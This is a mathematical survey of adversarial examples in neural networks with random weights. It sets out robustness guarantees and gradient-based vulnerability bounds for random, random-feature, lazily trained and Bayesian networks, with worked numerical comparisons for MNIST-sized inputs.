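# Robustness guarantees for random-feature networks and what they say about adversarial examples in trained networks

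## Adversarial examples and networks with random weights

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier assigns it to another class. The alteration is often too small for a person to notice. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed each pixel of a photograph by no more than the smallest step of an 8-bit image encoding, and the image classifier GoogLeNet gave the picture a different label. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) trace the first demonstrations to 2013 and report that new attacks quickly broke most of the defences that followed.

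Some theorists study adversarial examples in neural networks with random weights. Because the weights follow a known probability distribution, mathematicians can prove how far a typical input lies from the nearest input that the network classifies differently. For many architectures, this distance is roughly the input's norm divided by the square root of its number of coordinates. It is much harder to determine whether the same holds for trained networks.

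### Distances, networks and scales

Shafahi and colleagues say that a point x of class c admits an ε-adversarial example if some point within distance ε of x receives a label other than c. A network with random weights has no correct labels, so proofs about such networks concern only when the output changes class. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) distinguishes this "prediction change" definition from an "error region" definition, which requires the classifier's label for the altered input to differ from that input's true label. The adversarial distance of an input is the size of the smallest change that changes the predicted class.

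The size of a change u with coordinates u₁, …, u_d depends on the norm. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values |uᵢ|, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest |uᵢ|. Brightening every pixel of a 28 × 28 image by 0.01 is a change of 7.84 in ℓ1, 0.28 in ℓ2 and 0.01 in ℓ∞. Below, ‖·‖ without a subscript means the ℓ2 norm.

The networks in question pass the input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights and then, except at the output, applies an activation function to every coordinate. The usual choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), σ(t) = max(0, t). The last layer produces a single number f(x), whose sign is the predicted class. The gradient with respect to the input, ∇f(x), lists how fast the output changes as each input coordinate changes. For a small change u,

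f(x + u) ≈ f(x) + ⟨∇f(x), u⟩.

If this approximation holds over a large enough ball around x, a property known as local linearity, then moving x a distance of |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖ along the gradient, in the direction that shrinks |f(x)|, brings the output to zero. A slightly longer step flips its sign. As a fraction of the input's length, the step to zero is |f(x)| divided by the sensitivity ‖x‖ · ‖∇f(x)‖.

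Theorists usually scale the input to have norm √d, so that its coordinates have size about 1, and give each weight variance one over the layer's input width. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that every neuron then receives a number of size about 1, much as in practical networks. This convention loses no generality, because multiplying all the weights of a ReLU layer by a positive constant multiplies the output and the gradient by the same constant. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, note that the relative size of the perturbation needed to change the output's sign stays the same.

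### The linearity hypothesis and a random linear classifier

Early explanations attributed adversarial examples to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps together with overfitting. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that linearity was enough to cause them. If a linear function w·x has d weights with average magnitude m, and an attacker moves every coordinate of x by ε in the direction of the matching weight's sign, the output rises by εmd. The ℓ∞ size of the change is ε however large d is, so in high dimensions many imperceptible changes add up to a large effect on the output. Engineers build networks from nearly linear parts because such parts are easy to train, and on this account that near-linearity also makes the networks vulnerable.

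The hypothesis led to an attack, the fast gradient sign method, which moves each pixel up or down by ε according to the sign of the gradient of the training loss with respect to that pixel. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, the attack with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate of a linear softmax classifier to 99.9% and that of a piecewise linear maxout network to 89.4%.

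These rates are evidence that the gradient remains a useful guide over that distance, but they do not establish that the network is linear there. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested a strict version of the hypothesis, in which an image and its adversarial counterpart lie in the same linear region of the network, and found that they do not. The network was less linear along the attack's direction than along random ones. This result refutes the strict version but not a weaker one, because local linearity requires only that the gradient's total change be small, and an input can cross many region boundaries while the gradient changes only a little at each.

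The argument becomes an exact calculation when the weights are random. Let f(x) = w·x, where x has dimension d = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image. Draw each weight independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/784, so a typical weight has size 1/28. Fix an input of norm √784 = 28.

The output is a sum of 784 terms wᵢxᵢ, each about 1/28 in size and random in sign. Such terms mostly cancel, and their sum grows only as the square root of their number: 28 × 1/28 = 1. More exactly, f(x) is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance ‖x‖²/784 = 1. The gradient is w itself, at every input. Its squared norm is a sum of 784 squares averaging 1/784 each, so ‖w‖ is within a few percent of 1. The boundary w·x = 0 is a flat hyperplane, and its distance from x is

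|f(x)| / ‖w‖ ≈ 1, which is 1/28 ≈ 3.6% of the input's norm.

The shortest change that reaches the boundary is u = −f(x)w/‖w‖². It alters a typical pixel by only about 1/28, but every alteration pushes the output in the same direction, so the 784 contributions of about 1/784 add up to 1. When the change is in a random direction, the contributions mostly cancel, and the output moves by only about 1/28 per unit of length. Such a change would need a length of about 28, as long as the input itself, to have the same effect. A classifier can therefore be robust to heavy random noise but still misclassify an input after a small, chosen change.

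The same calculation holds for any input dimension d, not only 784. The output and the gradient norm stay near 1 while the input's norm is √d, so the change needed is about 1/√d of the input's norm. An image from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, has d = 3,072 and norm 55, so a change of 1.8% is enough. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, d is 150,528 and the change needed is about 0.26%.

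The other norms give similar fractions. In ℓ∞, shifting every coordinate by ε in the worst direction moves the output by ε times the sum of the |wᵢ|, about 22ε for d = 784, so ε ≈ 0.045 is enough. In ℓ1, the smallest attack changes only the coordinate with the largest weight, roughly 0.12, and must change it by about 8. For an input with coordinates ±1, that is 1% of the ℓ1 norm, but a single pixel so far outside its normal range is easy to spot. Daniely and Schacham raise this objection to results about changing only a few coordinates, and prefer ℓ2 for that reason.

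### What a bound can promise

Such calculations yield two kinds of theorem. A robustness guarantee proves that the adversarial distance is at least a given size, and a vulnerability bound proves that it is at most a given size. The linear classifier satisfies both. Since f(x) is a standard Gaussian and ‖w‖ is close to 1, the boundary is within a distance of 2 (7% of the input's norm) for about 95% of weight draws, and farther away than 0.1 (0.36% of the norm) for about 92%. A robustness guarantee in this sense can therefore hold for a classifier that most people would call fragile. For deep random networks, De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, proved a guarantee of order ‖x‖/√d up to logarithmic factors, and Daniely and Schacham proved a vulnerability bound of the same order. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional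 Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, use the random linear classifier to show that no general vulnerability bound could be essentially smaller than this.

Both statements above depend on fixing the input before drawing the random weights. They fail if the input can be chosen after w is known, because any input on the hyperplane w·x = 0 has adversarial distance zero, while the input 28w/‖w‖ has adversarial distance 28, its whole length. So no useful guarantee or vulnerability bound can cover all inputs of a linear classifier at once.

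Daniely and Schacham use Markov's inequality to extend the bound from one fixed input to most inputs, though not to all. If, for each fixed input, the bound fails with probability at most 1% over the weights, then the expected share of inputs for which it fails is at most 1% under any distribution of inputs. The chance of drawing weights for which it fails on more than 10% of inputs is therefore at most 10%. This argument requires the inputs to be independent of the weights. Training violates this requirement because it chooses the weights using data from the same source as the inputs that the network will later classify.

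### Blaming the network or the data

The random linear classifier is fragile because of its weights, and another classifier might separate the same inputs with a large margin. A separate group of theorems attributes fragility to the distribution of the inputs and applies to any classifier. These theorems all rely on the isoperimetric inequality. On a high-dimensional sphere, almost all of the area lies close to any given equator, so a region that covers a fixed fraction of the sphere lies close to nearly every point on the sphere.

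Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied two classes of points on concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in d dimensions. They proved that if a model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of order Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√d, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the Gaussian distribution function. For d = 500, this limit is about 0.10 at an error rate of 1% and about 0.21 at an error rate of one in a million. Trained networks came close to it. One ReLU network made no mistakes on 20 million random test points, yet an attack found errors at a mean distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The theorem does not apply to a model with no errors,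 and a network with quadratic activations and unlimited training data learned a boundary with none.

Shafahi and colleagues dispense with the assumption of errors. On the unit sphere, take any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the surface. A random point of that class is either misclassified or within distance ε of a point with another label, with probability at least

1 − V (π/8)^(1/2) exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2),

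where V is the peak density of the class relative to the uniform density. For uniform data (V = 1), d = 784 and ε = 0.1, this comes to 98.7%. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, reach a similar conclusion for images that a smooth function generates from a vector of k Gaussian variables. If no class takes up more than half of the data and the function stretches distances by at most a factor L, then a change of size 2L alters the label of more than 80% of images. A typical image, after normalization, has norm of about √k. Again the classifier need not make any errors. The conclusion would apply to human vision too, so if people do resist small perturbations, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with many latent dimensions.

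How much these theorems imply about real images depends on unknown quantities such as V. Real image classes are highly concentrated, so V can grow exponentially with d, and the bound then becomes uninformative. To isolate the role of dimension, Shafahi and colleagues imagined replacing each pixel of an MNIST image with a b × b block of identical pixels. The distance at which every possible classifier becomes vulnerable grows by a factor of b, as does the norm of the image, so their ratio stays the same. For a random linear classifier, however, the relative distance falls from 1/28 to 1/(28b). In the paper's experiments, normally trained classifiers also became much easier to fool on the enlarged images. The data cannot explain this change, which Shafahi and colleagues attributed to weakness in the training process.

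Daniely and Schacham make a related argument for studying the network. Their result applies to any input distribution, including those for which a robust classifier exists. They argue that these are the interesting cases, since an adversarial example counts as a mistake only because humans solve the task without being fooled by it.

### Four models, from no training to full training

The theory covers four kinds of network, which differ in how much of the network training can alter.

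In a random network, all the weights keep their randomly drawn values. As the hidden layers widen, each neuron sums more independent contributions. By the central limit theorem, the outputs at any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian with mean zero in the limit of infinite width, and the network becomes a random function f called a Gaussian process. Radford Neal described this limit for one hidden layer in 1996, and *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) extended it to deep networks. The covariance K(x, x′), which is the average of f(x)f(x′) over the random weights, determines the process completely. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) writes it as a recursion. Apart from a term for biases, the recursion starts from x·x′/d at the first layer, and each further layer replaces the current covariance with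 the average of σ(g(x))σ(g(x′)), where g is a Gaussian function with the current covariance.

A random-feature model has two layers. The first is random and fixed, and training fits only the output weights aᵢ in

f(x) = (1/√N) Σ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x),

where N is the width. The quantities σ(wᵢ·x) are the features, and with squared loss, fitting the aᵢ is ordinary linear regression on them. The model is linear in its trainable weights while remaining nonlinear in the input.

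In a lazily trained network every weight may move, but none moves far. The network then behaves like its linearization in the weights θ around their random start θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ⟨∇_θ f(x; θ₀), θ − θ₀⟩.

The gradient here is with respect to the weights, not the input. The inner product of the gradients at two inputs, ⟨∇_θ f(x; θ₀), ∇_θ f(x′; θ₀)⟩, is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output at x. Jacot and colleagues proved that as the width grows, the kernel approaches a non-random limit and stays there throughout training. Individual weights barely change, but there are so many of them that the output changes a great deal, much as tiny pixel changes add up in the linear classifier.

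The linearized model contains the random-feature model. In *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023) show that linearizing a two-layer network gives N features σ(wᵢ·x) from changing the output weights and N·d features σ′(wᵢ·x)x from changing the first-layer weights. Holding the first layer fixed leaves only the N features σ(wᵢ·x), which are those of the random-feature model.

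In the fourth case, feature learning, the hidden layers change substantially to fit the data. Whether training falls into this case or the lazy one depends largely on the size of the network's output at the start. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) repeats an experiment in which a network of 200 ReLU neurons learns to imitate one with three. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the larger network's weight vectors grow and gather around the target's three directions, while with a multiplier of 30 they hardly move, even though the loss still falls. Linearized networks don't capture feature learning and often appear to need more data than real networks. However, the paper also cites evidence that the fine-tuning of language models is close to linear in the weights.

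Theorists study networks with random weights partly because independence makes the mathematics possible, and partly because training starts from random weights. If adversarial examples exist before training, neither the data nor the training algorithm is needed to produce them. A proof for random weights also applies to most settings of the weights, so any robust network must be atypical in some way, and training would have to make it so. In the lazy case, the trained weights stay near their random starting values, so a proof about the initial network might extend to the trained one. None of this shows that adversarial examples persist through training. Bartlett and colleagues' proof relies on random networks being almost linear around an input, and they left open whether networks stay that way once trained.

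## Proofs that random networks resist perturbations below a certain size

De Palma and colleagues considered a fixed input x₀ with d coordinates of size about 1 and a network drawn at random afterward. They proved that, with high probability, the decision boundary (the set of points where f = 0) is at least about ‖x₀‖/√d away from x₀. Up to logarithmic factors in d, this bound holds in every ℓp norm with p ≥ 1, when the distance and ‖x₀‖ are measured in the same norm. The distance is therefore at least of order √d in ℓ1, 1 in ℓ2 and 1/√d in ℓ∞.

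The theorem applies in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers, where the network's output is a Gaussian process with covariance K. The problem is then to determine how close to x₀ such a random function can have a zero. De Palma and colleagues solved this problem for a broad class of Gaussian processes and showed that infinitely wide random networks belong to that class.

### Two conditions on the covariance

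Write ρ(x, y) for the typical (root-mean-square) difference between the outputs at two inputs:

ρ(x, y)² = K(x, x) − 2K(x, y) + K(y, y).

The theorem needs two positive constants C and M such that, for all x and y,

√K(x, x) ≥ C‖x‖ and ρ(x, y) ≤ MC‖x − y‖.

The condition on K keeps the output from being too small, and the condition on ρ keeps it from changing too fast. Together they imply that an input must move about ‖x₀‖/M in a given direction before the output typically changes by as much as its own size. C only sets the scale of the output, so it drops out of the result. For the random linear classifier, K(x, y) = x·y/d, and both conditions hold as equalities with C = 1/√d and M = 1.

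Under these conditions, the boundary enters the ℓ1 ball of radius r around x₀ with probability at most δ whenever

r ≤ δ√π ‖x₀‖ / [M (12√(ln 4d) + 8 ln d √(ln 2d) + 2√π)].

Dividing this radius by d^(1−1/p) gives a guarantee in ℓp, because the ℓ1 norm of a vector is at most d^(1−1/p) times its ℓp norm.

### How the proof works

The boundary enters the ball only if the output falls from its value at x₀ to zero somewhere inside. The proof therefore compares the output at x₀ with the largest drop possible within the ball.

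Suppose f(x₀) = z > 0 (the negative case is symmetric). Given this value, f is still a Gaussian process, but its mean is now zK(x, x₀)/K(x₀, x₀), which equals z at x₀ and changes slowly nearby. Let g(x) be this mean minus f(x), so that g is a Gaussian process with mean zero that vanishes at x₀. The condition on ρ implies that, everywhere in the ball, g has a standard deviation of at most MCr and the mean of f stays above κz, where κ = 1 − MCr/√K(x₀, x₀) is close to 1 for small r. The output can reach zero only if g exceeds κz somewhere in the ball.

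At any single point this is easy to rule out, but the ball contains infinitely many. Dudley's theorem bounds the expected maximum of a Gaussian process by counting how many points of a region are effectively different:

E[max g] ≤ 8√2 ∫ √(ln N(ε)) dε,

where the integral runs over all ε > 0 and N(ε) is the smallest number of balls of radius ε that cover the region, with distance measured by the typical difference in g. Points in the same small ball have nearly the same value of g, so they count as one, and the maximum of N Gaussian variables grows only like √(ln N). The ℓ1 ball is small in this sense. It has only 2d corners, and for ε between 1/√d and 1, at most (2d)^(1/ε²) Euclidean balls of radius ε cover the unit ℓ1 ball. The logarithm of that number grows with ln d and not with d itself, which is why the final bound loses only logarithmic factors. The integral gives

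E[max g] ≤ 8√2 · a · MCr, with a = ¾√(ln 4d) + ½ ln d √(ln 2d).

For a particular draw of the weights, the maximum may be larger than its expectation. The Borell–TIS inequality limits the excess:

P(max g ≥ E[max g] + t) ≤ exp(−t²/2s²),

where s is the largest standard deviation of g at any single point. The maximum over the whole ball thus has upward fluctuations no worse than those of one Gaussian variable, and here s ≤ MCr. So if κz is larger than E[max g], the output reaches zero with probability at most exp(−(κz − E[max g])²/2s²).

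The last step averages over z, which is Gaussian with standard deviation √K(x₀, x₀) ≥ C‖x₀‖. When |z| is below E[max g]/κ, the inequality offers no protection, and the proof counts every such case as a failure. Adding the small contribution from larger outputs gives

P(the boundary enters the ball) ≤ (16a/√π + 1) / (‖x₀‖/(Mr) − 1),

and solving for r gives the theorem. For small r the right-hand side is proportional to r, so halving the permitted failure probability halves the guaranteed radius. This is not an artefact of the proof. A random linear classifier also gives x₀ an output within t of zero with a probability proportional to t, and every such input is close to the boundary.

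### The size of the guarantee

For an MNIST-sized input with d = 784, norm 28, M = 1 and a failure probability of 5%, the bracket in the theorem is about 182 and the guaranteed ℓ1 radius is about 0.014. If the coordinates are ±1, this radius is less than 0.002% of the input's ℓ1 norm of 784. The matching ℓ2 radius is about 0.0005, and the ℓ∞ radius is about 0.000017, hundreds of times smaller than one step of an 8-bit image encoding.

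For the random linear classifier, the theorem guarantees a distance nearly 40 times too small. The classifier's output at x₀ exceeds 0.063 in absolute value with probability 95%, and its largest weight is about 0.12, so the ℓ1 distance from x₀ to its decision boundary exceeds roughly 0.5 with the same probability. Most of the gap comes from Dudley's theorem, which bounds the expected maximum change in output within the ball by 126 · MCr, whereas the linear classifier's output changes by at most about 3.4 · MCr. De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that neither Dudley's constant nor their covering estimate is sharp.

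The logarithms also matter at realistic sizes. Going from an MNIST image to a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels multiplies √d by 14, but the guaranteed ℓ1 radius grows only 6.5-fold, to 0.089. For the ℓ2 distance, the logarithms appear because the proof goes through the ℓ1 ball. Applying the same steps directly to a Euclidean ball, which can be covered by (1 + 2/ε)^d balls of relative radius ε, removes them and gives an ℓ2 radius of about 0.004 for d = 784, compared with 0.063 for the linear classifier. The theorem is therefore informative about how the distance scales with d, but its constant is too small to certify anything about an actual image.

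### One fixed direction

The theorem has a second part, about an input that moves along a single line. Fix a unit vector v before drawing the weights. With probability at least 1 − δ, the input can move a distance r along v without meeting the boundary, provided that

r ≤ πδ‖x₀‖ / (2M + π).

With the same numbers as before, r is about 0.86, or 3% of the input's norm. It now depends on the dimension d only through the norm, so the input can move by a fixed fraction of its norm however large d is.

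This part of the proof uses Rice's formula, which gives the expected number of zeros of a Gaussian process along a line from the rate at which the process changes. Dividing the output by its standard deviation at each point gives a process whose typical rate of change along the segment is at most 2M/(‖x₀‖ − r). The expected number of zeros on the segment is therefore at most 2Mr/(π(‖x₀‖ − r)), and the probability of at least one zero is no larger than this bound.

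For the linear classifier, a random hyperplane through the origin separates two points with probability exactly equal to the angle between them divided by π. A 5% chance corresponds to an angle of 9 degrees, which takes a sideways move of about 4.4. The guaranteed 0.86 is about a fifth of this, so the constant in the fixed-direction result is much more realistic.

The network's output changes about √d times as fast in the worst direction as in a fixed one, for the same reason as in the random linear classifier. The effects of a change chosen without looking at the weights mostly cancel, but an attacker who can see the weights can choose a change whose effects add up.

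### The architecture factor and pooling

To apply the theorem to networks, De Palma and colleagues tracked C and M from layer to layer. They found that the conditions hold with

M = √(pixels in the input / pixels in the last layer before flattening),

where flattening is the point at which a convolutional network turns its grid of features into a single vector. A fully connected network has M = 1, as does a convolutional network that keeps the image at full size. The variances of the weights and biases do not affect the bound. A ReLU layer with random weights and no biases multiplies K(x, x) by some factor and ρ² by no more than the same factor, so it cannot raise M. Skip connections, which add an earlier layer's output to a later one, leave M unchanged too.

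Pooling is the exception. A pooling layer replaces each block of b neighbouring pixels with their sum. If a perturbation shifts the features at all b pixels in the same way, the shifts add up, and ρ² can grow by a factor of b, while the output may grow less. The proof uses only the fact that the features at different pixels never have negative covariance, which ensures that K(x, x) does not shrink. It then assumes that the change grows as much as possible and the output as little as possible, so M increases by a factor of √b.

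Two rounds of 2 × 2 pooling reduce a 28 × 28 image to 7 × 7 and give M = 4. The guaranteed ℓ1 radius falls from 0.014 to 0.0034, and the fixed-direction distance from 0.86 to 0.39. Pooling the whole image down to one pixel gives M = 28 = √d, so the guaranteed relative distance falls from order 1/√d to order 1/d. These figures describe only the guarantee. A pooled network is less robust than an unpooled one only if its inputs and perturbations come near both extremes at once. De Palma and colleagues expect that similar techniques could refine the dependence on architecture.

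### Bayesian training, if the labels come from the same network

De Palma and colleagues extended their guarantee to classifiers drawn from a Bayesian posterior. The prior is the random network's probability distribution over classifiers, and conditioning it on the training labels gives the posterior. They assumed that the function that produced the true labels was also drawn from the prior.

Suppose we draw a target function from the prior, then draw a classifier from the posterior given the target's labels on the training inputs. Averaged over the target's possible labels, the classifier's distribution is exactly the prior. The classifier is therefore as robust as an untrained random network, whatever the training inputs are.

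The averaging weakens the result for any one dataset. If the overall failure probability is 5%, the failure probability could still exceed 50% for up to a tenth of label sets, weighted by how often the prior produces them, and a real dataset's labels could be among these. The result also applies to a single draw from the posterior, whereas Bayesian practitioners usually average the predictions of many draws, which gives a different distribution.

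*How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020) provides direct evidence against the premise. The researchers drew the weights of ResNet-20, a standard image classifier, from a standard Gaussian and fed in the CIFAR-10 training images. A typical draw put most of its probability on the same few classes for all the images, while the real labels divide evenly among ten classes. Rescaling the weights as engineers do before training led to similar results.

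The same researchers studied the "cold posterior effect", in which Bayesian networks often predict better after someone artificially sharpens the posterior. Sharpening should not help if the prior and the rest of the model are right. The effect disappeared in small networks with synthetic data generated from the prior. This fits the idea that real labels differ from those the prior generates, but other explanations remain possible. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors under several approximate inference methods and found that the choice of method and the amount of sharpening usually mattered more than the choice of prior. This weakens the cold posterior effect as evidence of a bad prior, but it does not change the ResNet-20 result on class assignments.

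De Palma and colleagues also cited reports that Bayesian networks are more robust than networks trained by gradient descent. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, re-examined several such reports and traced the apparent robustness to implementation errors. They then trained Bayesian networks with four inference methods, including Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is the most accurate but practical only for small networks. Simple gradient attacks defeated the networks trained with each method. This removes a reason to expect Bayesian training to produce unusually robust networks, but it is consistent with the theorem, which permits adversarial examples at distances of order ‖x‖/√d.

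### Guarantees for Gaussian processes trained on real data

An alternative is to condition on the labels that were actually observed, which requires no premise about where they came from. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes*, did this three years before De Palma's theorem and with the same two inequalities. A Gaussian process conditioned on a dataset is still Gaussian, with a mean and covariance that a computer can calculate. They bounded the probability that a function drawn from this posterior drops by more than a threshold h anywhere in a box around a test input:

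P ≤ exp(−η²/2ξ),

where ξ is the largest variance of the change in output across the box. To obtain η, subtract from h the largest drop in the mean and Dudley's bound on the expected maximum. The bound applies only if η is positive.

Here the constants depend on the data and on the test input, so an algorithm must compute them for each case. It tightens its estimates by branch and bound, splitting the box into smaller and smaller pieces, and in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with the dimension. On MNIST, Cardelli and colleagues therefore allowed changes only within small patches of the image. Their Gaussian process, which corresponds to a network with two hidden layers, was trained on 1,000 images. When they raised the permitted change per pixel from 0.05 to 0.15, the bound on the failure probability nearly doubled for some patches and hardly changed for others. A patch's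 prominence in the image did not predict its robustness.

Patanè, Blaas and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes*, removed the failure probability. They considered the model's final decision, which is the class it chooses after averaging over the posterior. Their algorithm bounds the lowest and highest probability that the model gives a class anywhere in a region, and keeps splitting the region until the bounds are as tight as the user wants. With two classes, if the whole range lies above or below one half, no perturbation within the region can change the decision. The algorithm always finishes, but *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes* (2019), which presents an earlier version, gives a worst-case running time that is exponential in the number of coordinates an attacker may change. De Palma's formula is trivial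 to evaluate in any dimension, but it does not depend on the data.

### The largest slope as a certificate

A more elementary guarantee uses the network's steepest slope, its ℓp-Lipschitz constant Λₚ, which is the largest value of |f(x) − f(y)| / ‖x − y‖ₚ over all pairs of inputs. The input must move at least |f(x)|/Λₚ from x for the output to reach zero. An upper bound on Λₚ therefore gives a guarantee for every input at once, including inputs chosen after the weights. The guaranteed distance shrinks to zero as x approaches the decision boundary.

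Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, determined Λₚ up to a constant factor for fully connected networks with L hidden layers of width N and no biases. They gave the hidden weights variance 2/N and the output weights variance 1, so that the output at x is about as large as ‖x‖. With high probability, Λₚ is then of order

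- √(d ln(eL)) for p between 1 and 2,
- d^(1−1/p) √(ln(eL)) for p of 2 or more.

The width N does not appear in these formulas, but they hold only when it is large enough. A robustness guarantee needs only the upper bound on Λₚ, which requires N to be at least a constant times dL⁴ ln²(eL). For MNIST-sized inputs and ten hidden layers, this is about 85 million neurons per layer times an unspecified constant. That width is impractical, but the guarantee does cover finite networks, unlike De Palma's theorem.

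The dependence on depth is mild, a factor of √(ln(eL)). An earlier upper bound for deep networks grew exponentially with L, and another avoided this only for widths above roughly d⁴L. With all weights fixed except those in the output layer, the slope at each input in a given direction is Gaussian. Inputs on the unit sphere about 1/L apart have substantially different slopes, and the sphere has room for roughly L^d such inputs. The largest of L^d independent standard Gaussians is about √(2d ln L), which explains the logarithmic factor. Dudley's theorem turns this heuristic argument into an upper bound, and Sudakov's inequality gives the matching lower bound.

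In such a network, the output at a fixed input x₀ is approximately Gaussian with standard deviation ‖x₀‖, so its absolute value exceeds 0.063‖x₀‖ with 95% probability. For an input of norm √d, the certified ℓ2 distance is therefore 0.063/A with one hidden layer, 0.035/A with ten and 0.026/A with a hundred, where A is the unspecified constant in the upper bound. Without a value for A, this certificate, like De Palma's, establishes only how the distance scales.

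The table compares the two routes for an input with coordinates of size 1. It leaves out constant factors and, in the last column, powers of ln d.

| Norm | Largest slope | Distance certified by the slope | Distance from the Gaussian process theorem, with M = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | √(d ln(eL)) | 1/√(ln(eL)) | √d |
| ℓ2 | √(d ln(eL)) | 1/√(ln(eL)) | 1 |
| ℓ∞ | d √(ln(eL)) | 1/√(d ln(eL)) | 1/√d |

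In ℓ2 and ℓ∞ the two routes give the same distance up to logarithmic factors, but in ℓ1 the slope certifies a distance smaller by a factor of about √d. The slope in ℓ1 is the largest entry of the gradient. Dirksen and colleagues showed that at a fixed input this entry is only of order √(ln d). But at some point in the input space one entry reaches about √(d ln(eL)), and the Lipschitz constant must be at least this large even if that point is far from x₀. De Palma's proof avoids this loss because it only involves a small ball around x₀. In ℓ2 and ℓ∞ the slope at a typical input is within a factor √(ln(eL)) of the maximum, so taking the worst case over the whole space loses little.

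The lower bounds on Λₚ hold for any biases, because removing the biases from a ReLU network never increases its Lipschitz constant. The upper bounds are weaker with Gaussian biases, since √(ln(eL)) becomes √L + √(ln N). The certified distance then shrinks with the square root of the depth, and a gap remains between Dirksen and colleagues' upper and lower bounds.

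## Proofs that gradient steps flip the output of a random network

De Palma and colleagues proved that the decision boundary is at least about ‖x‖/√d away from a typical input x, up to logarithmic factors. Their result doesn't show whether the boundary is actually that close, or whether an attacker could find it. Daniely and Schacham proved that it is that close, and that an attacker can reach it by following the gradient, for random ReLU networks whose layers shrink. A year later, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved the same for random two-layer networks of nearly any width below exponential in d, in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*.

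### Three facts that force a sign change

Take an input x of norm √d and scale the weights as before. The argument rests on three facts, each of which holds with high probability over the weights:

- Bounded output: |f(x)| ≤ a, where a does not grow with d.
- Large gradient: ‖∇f(x)‖ ≥ c, where c > 0 does not shrink with d.
- Local linearity: ‖∇f(x + u) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ c/3 for every u of length up to 2a/c.

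Suppose f(x) > 0, and move the input a distance s in a straight line against its gradient. The total change in output is the integral of the slope along this line. The slope starts at −‖∇f(x)‖, and by local linearity it never differs from that value by more than c/3. Hence

f(x + u) ≤ f(x) − s(‖∇f(x)‖ − c/3) ≤ a − (2c/3)s.

At s = 2a/c the right-hand side equals −a/3, so the sign has flipped. If f(x) < 0, a step along the gradient also flips the sign. Daniely and Mehalel use these constants in a sketch of their proof. The step length 2a/c does not depend on d, while the input has norm √d, so the perturbation is of order 1/√d relative to the input. The argument needs local linearity, because otherwise the output could fall steeply at x and then level off before reaching zero.

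### Shrinking layers and gradient flow

Daniely and Schacham's theorem concerns fully connected ReLU networks of constant depth in which each width is a vanishing fraction of the one before. For any nonzero input x₀ chosen before the random weights are drawn, gradient flow from x₀ flips the sign of the output within a path of length ‖x₀‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors. This happens with probability tending to 1 as the input dimension d grows. Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent with ever smaller steps, in which the input moves continuously in the direction that at each moment shrinks the output's absolute value fastest.

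In this theorem, the path turns with the gradient, so the gradient can change direction as long as its norm stays large. Daniely and Schacham ensure this with a surjectivity condition on the weight matrices. A matrix W with k rows is c-surjective if the vectors Wv with ‖v‖ ≤ 1 include the whole ball of radius c in k dimensions. It is (c₁, c₂)-surjective if every matrix made from at least a fraction c₁ of its columns is c₂-surjective.

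The condition mentions columns because of how the ReLU works. A neuron that is off passes zero to the next layer, which has the same effect as replacing its column in the next weight matrix with zeros. So at any input x the gradient, written as a row, is a product of t trimmed matrices,

∇f(x) = W_tˣ · … · W₂ˣ · W₁ˣ,

where Wᵢˣ keeps only the columns of neurons that are on at x. If each trimmed matrix is c₂-surjective, the product is c₂ᵗ-surjective. The product is a single row, and a single row is c-surjective exactly when its length is at least c. The gradient therefore has norm at least c₂ᵗ wherever a fraction c₁ of the neurons in each layer is on.

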